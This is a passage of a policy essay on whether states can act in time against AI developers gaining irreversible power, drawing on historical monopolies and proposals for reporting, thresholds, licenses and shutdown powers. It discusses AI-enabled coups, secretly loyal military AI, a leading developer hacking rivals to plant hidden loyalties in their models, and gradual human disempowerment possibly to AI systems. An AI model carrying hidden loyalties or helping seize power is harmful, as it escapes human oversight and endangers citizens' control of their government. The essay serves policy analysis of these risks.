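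Complete secrecy seems unlikely at companies with thousands of employees, some of whom talk to journalists. Anthropic must also publish accounts now that its shares trade on a stock exchange. Developers have volunteered technical data too. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported Anthropic's pretraining loss in response to OpenAI's disclosure a few weeks earlier. But the companies chose what to publish and when, and either could stop. A government that relied on voluntary disclosure would be most likely to lose its information when a developer had something to hide.

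### States that depend on the developers

A state might also keep its legal powers but lose its reasons to use them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without a coup or even a sudden advance in AI.

Their argument starts from the claim that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them. Workers pay taxes, soldiers can refuse orders and officials use their own judgment when they apply the law. If AI systems do most of the work, tax revenue comes mainly from AI profits and depends less on an educated or contented public. If machines also staff the police and the army, protest threatens the government less. Ministers who ask AI systems what the law means and how to change it may end up approving decisions they don't understand. Rivalry with other countries discourages any one government from reversing these changes.

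Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live off income such as oil revenue and so can ignore their citizens. Norway shows that oil wealth doesn't have to end democracy, although Norway was a democracy before it found oil. The comparison also suggests that such dependence can last for generations.

*Gradual Disempowerment* warns that people in general will lose influence, possibly to the AI systems themselves. This supports the third premise only if a few companies also own the systems everyone depends on. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this type take continued technical progress for granted, as this one does. Because the process is gradual, voters would have years to object while they still had some economic power. The loss of influence would be irreversible only if they waited too long, as people often do when each step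 makes life more convenient.

### What could slow the growth of power

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI models to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast models improve. If they are right, doublings of computing power are a bad guide to how long a state has to respond.

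They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. Making the trials faster means changing regulators and hospitals, which a better model can't do alone. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, similarly compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but did not act as independent beings.

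Kapoor and colleagues also question whether AI can take over AI research. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but they see a growing gap between its performance on these and on long, open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" them. This is compatible with the evidence that AI has sped up research at Anthropic, because a company can save a lot of time by automating only the checkable work. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, so the result may soon be out of date.

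Their argument is strong against the idea that a developer could take over the economy in a year or two, but it applies less well inside the company. A developer doesn't have to run a clinical trial before using a new model to write code, and it can change its own procedures faster than a hospital can. Slow organizational change also affects governments. If an insurance company needs five years to adapt to AI, a regulator may need just as long, and the delay then gives the state no advantage.

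The state also has lasting physical power over developers. AI models run on chips in large buildings that need land, permits and a lot of electricity. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. American officials can stop a chip shipment, have the electricity switched off or get a court order that the police can enforce, and no developer is close to being able to resist these measures.

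This is the best reason to doubt the third premise, but it has limits. The hold belongs mainly to one government, so a country without large data centers could face a dominant foreign developer with little more leverage than the people of Bengal had over a company in London. The hold also weakens over time for any given level of capability, because each year developers need about a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same result. Finally, the hold depends on officials being willing to use it, and a president may hesitate to switch off a system that runs the country's cyber defenses.

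It therefore seems unlikely that a private developer will gain irreversible power within a few years, but the chance is not negligible. The most plausible route is for a developer to widen its lead in secret, since developers already use unreleased models in their research. Taking power through a secretly loyal army would require much more to go wrong.

### Measures that shorten recognition

The fourth premise is about whether governments will adapt. They moved fast in 2026 when officials were alarmed, and a serious accident might make them move faster still. But the fastest actions were orders that officials soon withdrew. If three years of progress can happen in four months, a legislature that starts work after the acceleration begins will also be too late, however alarmed it is, so the power to act has to exist before then.

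Officials could use AI to read reports and draft rules faster. But by Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, a government that needs AI developers' products to regulate those developers has become more dependent on them.

The simplest way to aid recognition is to require developers to tell the government about powerful models before release. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites research showing that AI rules concentrate on deployment and later stages, when earlier design choices have already had effects that are hard to undo. Stix and colleagues want developers to report an internal system's abilities and safety measures to selected agencies before employees start using it widely. They cite as precedents government oversight of dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides that are still in the laboratory or in testing.

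Some of the legal basis may already exist. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 AI laws and bills in the United States and the European Union and found that most use "deploy" broadly enough to include a company's own use. The EU's AI Act covers systems a company puts into service "for own use". But the Act largely exempts research before release, and a developer would argue that its internal use is research.

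Reporting fails if the company lies, as Rockefeller did under oath about his purchases in 1874 and 1875. Inspectors with direct access to the model are harder to fool than officials who read a report, if they can recognize what they are looking at. Reporting also fails when nobody acts on it. The FCC's 1930s inquiry documented Bell's overcharging in detail, but Congress passed no law in response.

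### Measures that shorten the decision

Most of the historical delay was decision lag, so reducing it could shorten the response the most. A legislature can make part of the decision early by setting a threshold and the consequences for a company that crosses it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a voluntary version. Each developer would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures of this kind but sees several drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

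Any threshold in a law has a similar weakness, because engineers can find another way to get the same result. Legislators could let an agency update the measurement while keeping the consequence fixed, but a company would then lobby the agency about the measurement.

Agencies also miss deadlines, so Kornbluh wants an AI law to include default rules that take effect automatically when they do. Congress took this approach to hazardous waste in 1984, when it set dates after which companies could no longer bury certain untreated wastes unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued treatment standards by then. A strict default gives companies a reason to want the agency to finish on time, when they would otherwise benefit from its inaction.

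An AI law could work the same way by barring the release of models above a certain capability until an agency had published a safety standard for them. The ban would give developers a reason to help write the standard, but also a reason to push for a weak one, and an agency in a hurry might give in. A ban written years earlier might also block harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

A legislature can always move its deadlines. The European Union postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in July 2026, a few days before they were due to start. A default is therefore most useful when changing it takes a new majority, which companies may not be able to get.

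### Measures that shorten implementation

A decision takes effect faster if an official already has the power to carry it out. American merger law is a good precedent because it lets officials challenge a large merger before the companies combine. Under a plan in an expert report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, AI developers would similarly have to prove that they can shut a model down, and the state could order them to do it. According to Kornbluh, the plan also includes licensed auditors who would monitor the largest developers continuously.

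Such *standing powers* fail when the people who hold them don't use them. The Interstate Commerce Commission could have refused Bell's acquisitions between 1921 and 1934, but it approved 271 of 274. Regulators who see the same companies every week may come to share their outlook, and refusing a single request rarely seems important.

A license that expires deals with this problem by requiring an active decision to let the company continue. The expiry of the East India Company's charter gave its opponents their chance in 1813. But the Crown renewed the Hudson's Bay Company's 21-year license in 1838, several years before it was due to expire. AI licenses would have to be much shorter to be useful, because at one doubling every nine months, even a three-year license would span four doublings.

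Buying from more than one supplier makes it easier for a state to act against any one of them. Davidson and colleagues also recommend it for military AI because a hidden loyalty in one company's systems would then not control the whole force. This works only if the suppliers are independent, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a developer with a large lead might hack its competitors and plant loyalties in their models as well.

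NASA failed to keep the launch market competitive for a more ordinary reason. Marcuzzi and Terzi explain that most of the demand for SpaceX's launches came from its own Starlink satellites. Government contracts could keep a competitor in business but could not give it that many launches. A second AI supplier might have the same problem if the leading developer's best customer were its own research laboratory.

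### The danger of hurrying

Many of these measures could make the largest developers stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford secure laboratories, auditors and staff to apply for a license, while a start-up might not. Davidson and colleagues expect that a leading developer might lobby for restrictions on its competitors and use national security to justify them. Europe's privacy law raised concentration among the companies that supply websites for some months, and a licensing requirement would probably have a larger effect because it can keep a competitor out altogether.

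Limiting the rules to the few most capable models would protect smaller companies until one of them got close enough to the frontier to threaten the leaders. A regulator could reduce the problem by paying for the tests and setting a deadline for its answer, so that a newcomer would not wait longer than companies with more lobbyists.

The greater danger may be that unchecked power moves from companies to the executive. Davidson and colleagues think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. A president could deploy AI systems in the government and the army that follow presidential orders even when they break the law, without help from a dominant company. Davidson and colleagues also advise governments not to merge AI development into a single national project unless other risks make it necessary, because such a project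 could have a lead of many years and nobody outside it could check its systems.

The usual American safeguard is an independent agency, but Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court has weakened it by letting the president fire the heads of most such agencies at will. An agency that could shut down any model would therefore give the president much of that power. She suggests that the law spell out the agency's duties and give it its own source of funding. State attorneys general and citizens could also sue to enforce the rules, so that a president who protected a favored developer could not stop every case.

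Safeguards complicate the argument for a faster response because they take time. Court review lengthens the lag, and so does requiring two institutions to agree. These safeguards add less delay if officials can act first and defend the decision soon afterward. For example, a law could let an agency halt a model for 30 days and require it to publish its reasons and convince a judge before extending the halt.

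It also matters what the official can do with the power. An official who can only stop a model can already threaten its developer. One who can decide who uses it can also reward friends, and one who can give it orders can use it as a workforce. In 1858 the British government took over the East India Company's army and tax system and kept using them. A government that seized the most capable AI models would immediately end the company's control of them, but its citizens might find the government harder to remove than the company.
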